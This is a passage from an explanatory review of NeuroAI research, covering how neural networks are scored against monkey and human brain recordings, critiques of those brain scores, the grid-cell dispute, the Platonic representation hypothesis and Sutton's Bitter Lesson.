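Here the u's are the activities of the units and the w's are weights fitted to that neuron. The sum is kept this simple on purpose, since a more powerful formula might do the recognising itself and give the network undeserved credit. The method has five steps:

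1. **Record from the animal.** A monkey sees each picture for a tenth of a second while electrodes in its visual cortex pick up spikes. The researchers repeat each picture, often dozens of times, and average the responses.
2. **Record from the network.** They feed the same pictures to the network and save the activity of the units in one layer.
3. **Fit the weights.** Using some of the pictures, they find the weights that best reproduce the neuron's responses.
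4. **Test on new pictures.** They keep the weights fixed, predict the responses to the remaining pictures and calculate the correlation between prediction and measurement.
5. **Correct for noise.** They divide the result by the noise ceiling, the best score that any model could achieve given how much the recordings vary.

Suppose a layer has only two units. In step 3, the neuron fires 20 times a second for a picture that activates only the first unit, and 10 times a second for one that activates only the second. The weights are then 20 and 10. Four new pictures give these results:

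| New picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Predicted spikes per second | Measured spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 8 | 12 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 12 | 8 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.2 | 16 | 20 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20 | 16 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.6. To estimate the ceiling, the researchers split the repeats of each picture into two halves and measure the correlation between the halves. If it is 0.67, a standard correction for using only half the data raises it to 0.8. Dividing 0.6 by 0.8 gives a brain score of 0.75.

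Researchers make the last correction in different ways. A perfect model would have no noise of its own, so its correlation with these recordings would be the square root of 0.80, or about 0.89. Dividing by 0.89 lowers the score to 0.67. Squaring 0.67 gives the share of explainable variance (the variation between pictures that is not noise), which is 45 per cent. All three figures describe the same network and the same neuron, so scores from different papers are often not comparable.

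### Selecting for accuracy and getting a cortex

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) used this method on an unusual scale in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 in two rhesus macaques as the animals viewed 5,760 computer-made pictures of objects in eight categories, including faces, chairs and boats. The objects varied in size, position and angle. The backgrounds were random, so they didn't help identify the object, as water might have helped identify a boat.

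The team then generated nearly 6,000 small convolutional networks. Each design depended on 57 settings, such as the number of layers and the range of the random weights. The team chose about a third of the designs at random, another third for how accurately they sorted the pictures into categories, and the rest for how well they predicted the IT recordings.

Networks that sorted the pictures more accurately also predicted responses in inferior temporal cortex (IT) better. The correlation was 0.55 among the random designs and 0.78 among those selected for accuracy. The best networks selected for accuracy predicted IT responses as well as networks selected for predicting them. Accuracy was a much better predictor of a network's match to IT than any single design setting.

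These networks had at most three layers, which limited how well they could recognise objects in difficult positions. Yamins and colleagues built a larger, four-layer network by combining several smaller ones. They chose its design using objects and backgrounds that differed from those in the original pictures. On the original pictures, the network was as accurate as a simple classifier that used the recorded IT activity. Its top layer predicted 48.5 per cent of the explainable variance at the median IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. HMAX, a model designed to explain the higher visual areas, had done no better than a much simpler model of V2.

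To test whether an object's category was enough to predict the activity of cells in IT, the team compared the network with a hypothetical observer given only the category of each picture. The observer predicted IT activity significantly less well than the network did, and it explained effectively none of the activity in V4. The network's third layer explained 51.7 per cent of the variance in V4. The V4 result is the more impressive one, because the researchers had selected the network only for what its top layer could do.

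About half of the explainable variance remained unexplained. The search had adjusted the networks' designs but never corrected individual weights after an error, so the networks had not learned in the usual sense. Networks with trained weights gave similar results. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) compared IT with the kind of network that was then setting records in computer vision. According to *STSBench*, later researchers found that the order of the layers also matches the order of the brain areas, with early layers predicting V1 best and later layers predicting V4 and IT best.

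### Brain-Score

If making a network more accurate also made it more like the brain, engineers would produce better models of the brain without trying to. *Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) tested whether more accurate networks were still more like the brain. It introduced a public platform that gives any network three scores and averages them. Two of the scores apply the linear method to recordings from V4 and IT.

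The third concerns behaviour. In earlier experiments, 1,472 people had seen pictures for a tenth of a second each and chosen which of two objects was present. A network scores well if it tends to make mistakes on the same pictures as people do, so a network that never made a mistake would not get a perfect score.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet (first guess) | V4 | IT | Behaviour | Brain-Score |
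|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 57.7% | 0.631 | 0.589 | 0.245 | 0.488 |
| CORnet-S | 74.7% | 0.650 | 0.600 | 0.382 | 0.544 |
| DenseNet-169 | 75.9% | 0.663 | 0.606 | 0.378 | 0.549 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 0.644 | 0.590 | 0.351 | 0.528 |

The 2018 version of the platform did not divide these correlations by the noise ceiling. The ceiling for IT was 0.817, so the best network reached about 74 per cent of it.

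Among networks with less than 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, accuracy and Brain-Score had a correlation of 0.92. Above 70 per cent, Schrimpf and colleagues found no significant relationship. PNASNet, the most accurate network they tested, ranked 13th on Brain-Score. It did better than people on some pictures, which lowered its score for behaviour.

The neural scores also differ surprisingly little. AlexNet is within 0.02 of the best network on IT, and nearly three quarters of its overall gap to DenseNet-169 comes from the behavioural score. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) later found a similar split among more than 600 networks. The match to behaviour kept improving with scale, while the match to neurons levelled off.

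Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that further progress would need more guidance from neuroscience, and CORnet-S was an attempt to supply it. Its designers gave it four areas, named after V1, V2, V4 and IT, and recurrent connections, which send a layer's output back into the same layer. Such connections are common in the cortex but absent from AlexNet. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes how the designers used Brain-Score to choose between versions. Recurrence was the best predictor of both Brain-Score and accuracy on ImageNet. The paper also reports that CORnet-S was more accurate than other networks of similar size, so comparison with the brain helped to produce a slightly better network, though only among small ones.

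### Pictures designed to drive neurons

In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo at MIT used a network to design pictures that would push chosen neurons in V4 beyond their usual range. This was a harder test than predicting a neuron's response to one more picture of a chair, which is fairly easy because the new picture resembles the old ones.

*How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution* reuses the recordings and describes the original experiment, which involved three macaques and 640 pictures of objects on natural backgrounds. For each recording site, the researchers fitted a model based on the internal activity of AlexNet, then used the model's predictions to generate new images.

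The calculation resembles the backpropagation used in training, but the program kept the weights fixed and adjusted the picture instead. It worked out how each pixel affected the predicted firing rate, changed every pixel slightly in the helpful direction, recalculated the prediction and repeated these steps many times. The finished images were odd, abstract patterns with no recognizable objects.

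When the monkeys saw the images meant to excite a single site as much as possible, the targeted sites fired about 40 per cent more on average than they had for the natural pictures. The researchers had only partial success in exciting one site while keeping its neighbours quiet, which is harder because nearby cells often respond to the same things.

*Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* presents such experiments as a move beyond correlation towards causal evidence. The evidence is causal for the picture's effect on the neurons. The researchers changed what the monkey saw, and the neurons responded roughly as the model had predicted, well outside the range of the pictures used to fit it. But the researchers changed nothing inside the cortex, so the experiment doesn't show that a V4 neuron arrives at its response by the same steps as the network. DiCarlo was content to leave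 that question open, saying "Whether you understand how the model works or not, it's already useful" in Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*.

### Language models and the human brain

Neuroscientists cannot study sentences in monkeys, so they use coarser recordings from people. In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues applied the linear method to 43 language models. The simplest represented each word as a fixed list of numbers. The most advanced were transformers, which also take the surrounding words into account when representing a word.

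The researchers used three existing sets of recordings from areas of the brain that respond to language. They fitted the weights on 80 per cent of the material, tested them on the rest, and repeated this five times with different splits. They estimated the noise ceiling from how well other people's recordings predicted a given person's. The best model overall was the largest version of GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word.

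| People | Task | Recording method | Noise ceiling | GPT-2's share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Reading sentences | fMRI, which tracks blood flow | 0.32 | Close to 100% |
| 5 | Reading word by word | Electrodes on or in the brain | 0.17 | Close to 100% |
| 5 | Listening to stories | fMRI | 0.20 | 32% |

The ceilings are very low, so a score of nearly 100 per cent does not mean the theory is complete. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in the recordings. The monkeys' IT recordings had a ceiling of about 0.82, which left far more room for a model to fail.

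Models that were better at predicting the next word also had higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44, and were better at predicting how long people spent reading each word. Skill at other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two sentences mean the same, had no such relationship with brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain's language system is also optimised for prediction. However, the ready-made models they compared differed in many ways at once. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery* offers a different explanation, in which learning to predict words happens to produce features that are useful for many purposes, including predicting brain recordings.

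GPT-2 reached about 51 per cent of the ceiling on average even with its initial random weights, before any training. To check whether the number of units alone could explain this, the researchers gave each word an equally long list of random numbers, which reached less than 15 per cent. Some of the match therefore comes from the way a transformer combines words, whatever it has learned. Schrimpf and colleagues speculated that engineers' choice of architecture plays a part like that of evolution, which gives a child's brain a useful structure before the child hears any speech.

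### Explaining a brain by how it came to be

The work on vision suggested a general theory of what neuroscientists should try to explain, which Blake Richards, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues set out in 2019 in *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*. They proposed that neuroscientists explain brains in the same terms as deep networks. The designers of a deep network choose an objective, which is the quantity that learning should improve, such as accuracy in naming objects; a learning rule, which determines how the connections change; and an architecture, which determines how the units are arranged and connected. The designers do not decide what each unit will respond to, which results from these choices and the data.

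Physiologists had traditionally explained a brain area by its neurons' tuning, meaning what makes each of them fire. This worked well for Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells, which can mostly be described as responding to an edge at a certain angle in a certain place. Many cells in IT, and many units in AlexNet, have no such short description. Yet an engineer can briefly explain how AlexNet's units arose, and anyone with the same pictures and code can train a similar network. If IT cortex is like AlexNet in this respect, even perfect recordings might never yield a list of neurons' preferences short enough to understand.

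The objective belongs roughly to Marr's top level, since it concerns what a system is for. Marr's middle level describes the procedure a system uses, but the learning rule and the architecture describe how that procedure develops. A neuroscientist could know all three of Richards's components for IT cortex and still not know how it distinguishes a dog from a fox. Biologists accept a similar limit when they explain an animal's shape by natural selection without describing how the animal grows into that shape.

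This is nevertheless the strongest case that AI gives neuroscience explanations as well as tools. The networks of Yamins and colleagues suggest that IT neurons respond as they do because a layered system needs such responses to recognise objects, whereas a program that tracks a mouse's paws does not explain why the mouse's neurons fire. *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence* (Schrimpf 2020) describes such models as hypotheses about mechanisms, which recordings and behaviour can prove wrong. Researchers can also change a network's objective or wiring and see whether it still matches the brain, but they can hardly make such changes in a monkey. The distributional theory of dopamine also came from AI, but it concerns one kind of signal, whereas this approach covers a whole chain of visual areas and perhaps language.

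However, the evidence for the three components is uneven. Yamins and colleagues tested architectures and an objective but used no learning rule to set their networks' weights. AlexNet's learning rule is backpropagation, which nobody has shown to operate through several layers of a brain. Its objective is also doubtful as a model of the brain's, because AlexNet learned from over a million labelled photographs and a young monkey gets no labels. *Synthesizing images to map neural networks to the human brain* notes that some networks trained without labels also capture properties of biological vision. This makes the general approach more plausible for a real animal, but it also means that a good match with the cortex does not reveal which objective the cortex has.

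## From 2018: does predicting brain activity show a shared mechanism?

By 2018 trained networks predicted activity in the visual cortex better than any other model, and by 2021 language models appeared to predict some recordings of the human brain almost perfectly. Many researchers took these brain scores as a sign that the networks work somewhat like brains. Others examined what the scores depend on and found that some networks scored well for the wrong reasons, and that some became more capable without becoming more like the brain. These findings matter because a full merger of the two fields would require brains and machines to use similar procedures.

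### The gap between prediction and mechanism

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argue that good predictions, including high brain scores, do not show that two systems share a mechanism. They borrow an example from Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin, in which a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, although one contains a chip and the other contains gears.

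The same thing can happen with a neuron. Suppose a neuron fires 20 times a second for anything shaped like a cat and 5 times a second for anything shaped like an elephant. A unit in a network has an activity u of 1 for fur and 0 for wrinkled skin. Across ordinary photographs, this formula predicts the neuron perfectly:

predicted firing = 5 + 15u

The formula works only because cats have fur and elephants have wrinkled skin. If the monkey sees a cat's shape covered in elephant skin, the neuron fires 20 times a second, but the formula predicts 5. A standard brain score would not reveal this error, because the test pictures come from the same collection as the pictures used to fit the weights.

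Even without such coincidences, a linear fit cannot identify a network's parts. If one network has two units with activities a and b, and another has units with activities a + b and a − b, every weighted sum of the first pair is also a weighted sum of the second, so both can predict a neuron equally well. Networks whose activity varies in more independent ways also tend to predict the cortex better, whatever their design or training, so a high score may partly reflect having more independent predictors.

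Marin Dujmović and colleagues, whose work Bowers and colleagues describe, tested the problem with a deliberately bad network. They added a small patch of pixels to photographs of objects, at a position that depended on the object's category, and the network learned to classify the pictures by the patch. They then compared the network with a monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex using representational similarity analysis. This method measures how different the responses to each pair of pictures are, in the network and in the brain, and checks whether the two sets of differences agree. When the researchers put the patches close together for categories that the cortex responded to similarly, the network scored about as well as one trained on ordinary photographs, even though it had learned almost nothing about the objects.

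Brain scores also used to rest on little data. When Bowers and colleagues wrote, Brain-Score's rating for IT came from five studies that used three monkeys in total and two very similar sets of pictures. One network scored 0.783 on one test of the primary visual cortex and 0.245 on another.

### What vision networks get wrong

As a remedy, Bowers and colleagues propose controlled experiments, in which a researcher changes one feature of a picture and sees whether people and networks respond alike. Psychologists have run such experiments on human vision for over a century. According to the review, networks reproduce almost none of the findings.

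| Experiment | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| A cat's shape with an elephant's skin | See a cat | One network answered "elephant" with 64% confidence, and "cat" was not in its top three |
| Silhouettes with jagged outlines or rearranged parts | Rearranging the parts does more harm | Jagged outlines do more harm |
| A familiar figure with one line moved from above its neighbour to below it | Rarely mistake it for the original | Often mistake it for the original |
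| Two slightly offset lines inside a square, then with more squares added | The first square makes the offset harder to judge, and the extra squares make it easier again | Standard networks do not show the second effect |
| About a million pictures of random static with arbitrary labels | Have far less capacity to memorise them | Can learn the labels |

CORnet-S, which its designers built to resemble the ventral stream, also relies largely on texture. Brain-Score averages over all the pictures, so this reliance was not visible in the network's high score for behaviour. Other researchers measured how closely people and networks agree in which pictures they get wrong, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the pictures showed only the edges of objects, the top ten networks on Brain-Score reached 0.17.

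Some of these failures may be fixable. Researchers have made networks rely more on shape by changing their training pictures or design, although these networks still tend to use local details where people use the overall outline. Linsley and Serre (2023) replied to Bowers and colleagues in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*. They accepted that networks often match human accuracy by different means, and showed that the problem was getting worse as networks grew, but they blamed the training data and learning algorithms, which engineers can change. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defended deep networks as a general modelling framework that can cover human cognition broadly as well as individual psychological effects.

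The older psychological models that Bowers and colleagues recommend have a different weakness. One of them explains many findings by describing objects as arrangements of simple parts, but it cannot take a photograph as input. A researcher must therefore choose between a model that recognises photographs in a partly inhuman way and one that explains how people recognise shapes but cannot recognise photographs. The experiments in the table show that current networks do not see as people do, but they do not rule out a trained network that does.

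### More accurate networks, no better models of cortex

In 2018 Brain-Score's designers found that the link between accuracy and brain scores weakened among the most accurate networks. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) reported in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* that this link had since reversed. On three sets of IT recordings from the Brain-Score website, networks that were more accurate on ImageNet had become worse at predicting the neurons' responses.

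They checked this with 135 networks and recordings from 95 neurons in two monkeys. Each monkey saw only 14 photographs, but the researchers showed every photograph at many positions so they could map which parts of it made a neuron fire. They found the same trade-off, with one network that had 84.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet predicting the neurons no better than another with 74.3 per cent. Judging by the maps, this may be because the neurons responded to faces, to other objects and to things that usually accompany faces, while the best-fitting units in highly accurate networks responded strongly to the background.

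The team then trained six networks with an extra penalty for relying on different parts of a picture than people do. The data on people came from an online game and covered about 200,000 pictures. The six networks predicted the neurons significantly better than the best standard network in both monkeys. This supports Linsley and Serre's view that training is a bigger obstacle than design. However, the neurons all came from areas that respond strongly to faces, and 28 photographs are a small sample of what a monkey sees.

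Gokce and Schrimpf avoided another weakness of such comparisons, which is that ready-made networks differ in many ways at once. They trained their networks themselves, varying the size, the design and the number of pictures separately. Their fitted curves for the match to behaviour and to neurons are:

behaviour = 1 − 1.4C^(−0.06)

neurons = 0.48 − 0.55C^(−0.16)

Here C is the training computation, in units of 10¹³ operations, and 1 is a perfect score. The first curve approaches 1 so slowly that halving the remaining mismatch takes about 100,000 times as much computation. The second never rises above 0.48. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

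Training without labels led to the same plateau. Adding pictures helped more than adding weights, and the best way to use ten times the computation would be to train a network twice as large on about five times as many pictures. Before any training, convolutional networks matched the cortex fairly well and transformers scored much lower, but with enough data the designs reached similar scores. If very different designs end up with the same score, neuroscientists cannot use it to determine which design resembles the cortex.

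The two studies differ on whether the match to neurons falls or levels off. They used different recordings, and Linsley and colleagues did not train most of their networks under matched conditions. But both contradict the hope that engineers would keep improving models of the visual cortex just by making networks more accurate.

### Language models and the length of a sentence

The scores for language models had a more basic problem. In their 2021 study, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues chose at random which sentences to keep back for testing. In the main experiment, people read short passages one sentence at a time. Brain activity measured close together in time tends to be similar, partly for reasons unrelated to what the person is reading. A model trained on the activity for the first and third sentences of a passage can therefore estimate the activity for the second, even if it captures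 nothing about the text.

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) built a model that contained no information about language. It gave each passage its own code and made the codes of neighbouring sentences similar. The team included Idan Blank, who co-wrote the 2021 study. With randomly chosen test sentences, the model predicted the recordings better than GPT-2. It also accounted for 82 per cent of the variation that GPT-2 explained in one part of the experiment and 63 per cent in the other.

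When the researchers held out whole passages for testing, timing could no longer improve GPT-2's predictions of brain activity. They then asked how much of the model's remaining success simple features could reproduce.

| Features used | Share of GPT-2's explained variation, part 1 | Part 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the sentence and its position in the passage | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Plus a fixed list of numbers for each word | 81.2% | 90.1% |
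| Plus which meaning of each word applies | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Plus the grammatical structure of the sentence | 89.9% | 97.8% |

GPT-2 could therefore have achieved most of its score with almost none of the context-sensitive processing that distinguishes it from older models. In total, it explained only 3 to 4 per cent of the variation in the recordings, before any correction for noise.

The evidence was weaker for the idea that a transformer is brain-like even before training. Sentence length and position accounted for 98 per cent of an untrained GPT-2's score in one part of the experiment and 100 per cent in the other. The researchers had added up the network's activity over all the words in a sentence, so even random weights gave a rough measure of the sentence's length.

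The same group extended the analysis to more models in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). The 2021 study had suggested that models like GPT-2, which read from left to right, were especially brain-like. With better methods, these models did not consistently predict brain activity better than recurrent networks or models that read in both directions. As in earlier work, models that take context into account still predicted all three sets of recordings better than fixed lists of numbers for each word. Hadidi and colleagues stress that many other studies avoid these mistakes. Feghhi and colleagues had noted that complex features might matter more in data sets with many hours of recordings from each person.

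Recent work suggests that the match between language models and brains is real but consists largely of shared information about words. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that models predicted the brain activity of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. But the predictability of the next word did not explain which layers of a model matched the brain best. This counts against the theory that models match brains because both predict the next word.

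Larger models may also be diverging from the brain's language areas. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues claimed in the title of a 2025 paper that large language models "outgrow the human language network". *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) may help to explain why. As models train, they come to predict activity in the left side of the brain, which handles most language processing in most people, better than activity in the right. This difference emerged as the models learned the rules of language, and was less closely related to their ability to use language to deal with the world. If the language areas mainly handle such rules, a model could improve at reasoning without becoming more like them.

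*Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* found two main topics on which language models predicted brain responses poorly: social and emotional understanding, and common sense about physical objects. Further training on those topics improved GPT-2's predictions, although all the recordings came from people following stories.

Some evidence does suggest that a model's match to brain activity affects how well it works. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained a language model to stop matching brain recordings while keeping its general ability to model text. The model did worse on tests of language than a comparison model that kept the match. This is more than a correlation, because the experiment changed the network and measured the effect. But brain recordings contain information about words and sentences, and a model that loses whatever predicts the recordings may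 lose some of that information too. The experiment shows that models and brains share useful information about language, but not whether they process it in the same way.

A similar dispute has begun over reasoning. De Varda and colleagues found that, across seven tasks, people took longer on problems for which a reasoning model wrote out more working. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues, including Bowers, objected in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (2026) that this does not show a shared way of reasoning. For example, long division takes longer than addition whether a person uses a pencil or an abacus, even though the two methods differ.

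### The grid-cell dispute

Blake Richards and colleagues had hoped to use trained networks to identify a brain area's objective. If a network trained for some task develops the same kinds of cells as the brain, that might suggest the brain evolved or learned to do that task well. Grid cells became the main test of this reasoning.

When a rat explores a room, a place cell in its hippocampus fires in one or a few spots. A grid cell, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fires at many spots in a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Many neuroscientists think grid cells help with path integration, which is tracking position by adding up one's own movements. For example, an animal that walks three metres north and four metres east could work out that it is five metres from its starting point.

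In 2018 Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei trained recurrent networks to do path integration and found units with grid-like firing, although many of the grids were square. The same year, a team led by DeepMind reported hexagonal grids, the kind found in animals. It seemed that the task alone might explain the grid pattern in animal brains.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks on the task. Most learned to estimate position to within 10 centimetres in a square 2.2 metres wide. Few had any grid-like units, even though the researchers counted every network in which at least one unit passed the threshold.

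What mattered was the form of the answer that the network had to give. Networks that reported their position as coordinates did not develop grids. Nor did networks whose output units each had a simple bump of activity around a preferred place. Grids appeared when each bump had a ring of negative values around it, as in this example:

target activity = e^(−d²/2) − 0.5e^(−d²/8)

Here d is the distance from the unit's preferred place. The target is 0.5 at the centre, falls to about −0.17 at a distance of 2, and returns almost to zero further away. Real place cells don't have this ring of negative values. Older, hand-built models of grid cells used a similar mix of excitation nearby and inhibition further away, because this makes activity settle into regularly spaced peaks. By choosing this target, the researchers therefore supplied much of the pattern themselves.

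The result also depended on details that the earlier papers did not mention. Their published code used a slightly different target from the one they described. When Schaeffer and colleagues searched the range of settings in which theory predicted grids, only one of 1,086 networks produced grids as clear as those from the published code. Two networks with identical settings but different random starting points failed. The spacing of the grids followed the width of the target, and almost every network had grids of only one spacing, whereas grid cells in the brain form several groups, each with a spacing roughly 1.4 times that of the next smaller one.

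The main reply is *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, by Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, including Surya Ganguli, whose essay argues for a single science of intelligence. The paper uses the mathematics of pattern formation to explain when a network trained on path integration will develop hexagonal grids. The network needs targets with the negative ring, and units whose activity, like a neuron's firing rate, cannot fall below zero. On this view, it's no objection that grids disappear without those conditions, because the theory explains why the conditions are needed. The paper also reports that its trained models fit recordings from real neurons significantly better than hand-designed models did.

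The critics, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, were not persuaded. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), they concluded that the brain's grid cells probably have a different origin from the one the theory proposes. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), they repeated that networks almost never develop grids unless researchers put them in by other means.

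The review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) gives path integration a larger role than the critics do. Several kinds of model now produce grids when they combine path integration with a requirement to represent position efficiently. Efficiency alone also produces hexagonal grids, but these do not line up with one another as the brain's grids do. Most models still produce grids with only one spacing, and none has reproduced the brain's apparent method of updating position, which uses cells that respond to location and movement together.

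Path integration is therefore probably part of the explanation, but training networks on it does not reliably produce grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that these networks would almost certainly not have led anyone to predict grid cells if biologists had not already found them. The distributional theory of dopamine did better in this respect, because it led researchers to a pattern they had ignored.

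### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that capable systems should come to represent the world in similar ways, whatever they are made of. They compared networks trained on pictures with networks trained on text, and found that larger networks matched more closely in which things they represented as alike. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what we perceive.

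One way to measure such agreement is to compare nearest neighbours, the items that each network represents most similarly to a given item. Suppose a vision network's three nearest neighbours for a picture of a beagle are pictures of a poodle, a wolf and a cat. If a language model's three nearest neighbours for the caption "beagle" are "poodle", "wolf" and "fox", the networks share two neighbours out of three. Averaging this overlap over many items gives a score for the pair of networks.

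Huh and colleagues also described what the networks might be converging on. In their simplified account, the similarity between two events in an ideal representation depends on how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

similarity(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If beaches and sand each appear in 10 per cent of scenes, both would appear together in 1 per cent by chance. If both actually appear in 8 per cent, the ratio of actual to expected is 8. A network could learn this ratio from photographs or from descriptions, because the ratio depends on the scenes and not on the medium. If the account is right, an animal's brain might learn something similar through its senses.

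*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if brains share the common representation, the factors that push networks towards it, such as size and skill, should also make those networks match brains better. In vision, the match improves at first and then levels off, as Gokce and Schrimpf's study shows. The hypothesis may still be true of networks but not of brains. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, point out that the best way to represent the world depends on the system's limits, and brains and computer chips have quite different limits.

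Critics also doubt the evidence from networks. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the link between a network's performance and its agreement with other networks appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Gröger and colleagues (2026), challenges the hypothesis on technical grounds. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), their work suggests that some of the apparent agreement may be accidental, because larger networks offer more opportunities for chance correlations.

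Philosophers raise the separate problem that a unit's activity alone does not settle what it represents. A unit that responds to cats and also to foxes at dusk might represent "cat" and sometimes make mistakes, or it might correctly represent "cat or fox at dusk". Two networks may therefore have similar activity without representing the same thing. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks share a common structure but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that a set of probabilities about the world is not itself a representation, so representations could not converge on it.

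### A test based on differences between brains

Feather and colleagues agree that NeuroAI needs a clearer standard of success and propose the NeuroAI Turing Test. A model passes if it behaves like the animal and its internal activity differs from an animal's brain activity no more than one animal's brain activity differs from another's.

The usual noise ceiling is the score that a perfect model of one particular brain could reach. No two brains are identical, so we should not expect a good general model to reach it. Suppose that, after correction for noise, one monkey's cortex predicts another's with an average score of 0.67, and a model scores 0.60. The model is far from a perfect score of 1, but it predicts about 90 per cent as well as a second monkey's cortex does.

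To run the test, researchers choose a measure of similarity and use it to score every pair of animals, then the model against each animal. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of scores and the model's scores are not systematically worse.

By this standard, some models do surprisingly well:

- **Close to another brain.** The best models reach about 90 per cent of the animal-to-animal score in monkey IT cortex and in the mouse visual cortex, and a similar level for some scans of people looking at natural scenes. They also come close in the entorhinal cortex of rats and mice, the home of grid cells.
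- **Well short of another brain.** Models do much worse in a part of the monkey's frontal cortex, on a task that involves predicting what will happen next. There is also a clear gap for scans of people listening to sounds.

Gokce and Schrimpf measured the vision models' plateau in IT using the same classic recordings on which Feather and colleagues found models close to the animal-to-animal score. At least in IT, the networks may have stopped improving partly because the recordings contain little more activity shared between monkeys for them to predict. Feather and colleagues conclude that neuroscientists need new and harder data sets.

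Comparing one animal's brain with another's also guards against criticizing networks unfairly. In 2024 Malhotra and Bowers argued that networks' success in predicting IT comes disproportionately from processing picture backgrounds. Feather and colleagues reply that IT neurons themselves carry information beyond an object's category, including its background. A network that responds to backgrounds is at fault only if it does so more than another monkey's brain would, or in a different way. Linsley and colleagues' maps suggest that highly accurate networks do differ from monkeys' brains in this respect.

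A model can pass the test because a study has too few animals to reveal a difference, and many monkey studies have only two or three. The result also depends on the measure of similarity and the choice of pictures. If every furry animal in the set is a cat, a unit that detects fur may predict the responses of a monkey's neurons as well as another monkey's brain does. Feather and colleagues allow controlled experiments within the test, so researchers could include the cat with an elephant's skin and see whether the model still responds as a second monkey would.

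## From 2019: AI progress with little neuroscience, and the dispute over aims

Comparing a model with a second monkey's brain is a sensible test for someone who studies monkey brains, but an engineer who wants to sort photographs has no reason to run it. AI researchers usually judge a system by how well it performs, whatever happens inside it, while neuroscientists want to explain how the brain works. This difference in aims is the strongest objection to a single science of intelligence, because it could remain even if the two fields shared all their tools and many of their questions.

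The two standards can rank the same systems differently. PNASNet, the most accurate network in Brain-Score's first comparison, came only 13th as a model of the brain. It succeeded on pictures that people got wrong, which an engineer would count as an advantage and a neuroscientist as a fault in the model.

A science can include people with different aims. Some chemists want a new drug and others want to know why a reaction happens, but they read the same journals because a chemist with the wrong theory will eventually make the wrong compound. The objection is therefore serious only if engineers can keep improving AI without knowing how brains work, which they have mostly done in recent years.

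### The bitter lesson

The best-known explanation comes from Richard Sutton, who had helped devise temporal-difference learning, drawing partly on animal behaviour. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit large amounts of computation had outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge. The available computing power hardly changes during a typical project, so building in expert knowledge looks like the best way to improve. Over a slightly longer period, computation becomes far cheaper, and a general method that can use it performs better.

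Suppose expert knowledge makes a program as good as a simpler one with ten times the computing power. If the price of computation halves every two years, the simpler program will catch up in under seven years, unless the expert program can use the extra power equally well. Sutton thought that hand-built knowledge often kept programs from doing so because it made them more complicated. His examples included chess and Go, where programmers spent years encoding the ideas of strong players, but their programs lost to ones that relied on search and learning.

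Sutton's second lesson was that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He argued that researchers should therefore stop building in simple ideas about space, objects or symmetry, and build only methods that can discover such things.

This argument counts against copying the brain's specialised regions, as Ganguli and others propose, but not against borrowing a general learning rule from the cortex, which is the sort of method Sutton wanted. In discussing computer vision, even Sutton credits modern networks with one built-in idea, convolution, which goes back to Hubel and Wiesel's experiments on cats. His lesson also generalises from past cases and depends on computation continuing to get cheaper.

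Some neuroscientists think their field should learn the same lesson. The Transmitter asked nine experts about a proposal to train large models on vast amounts of neural data. Training such models would bring the methods of the two fields closer, but neuroscientists would then have to explain a large network as well as a brain.

### The transformer

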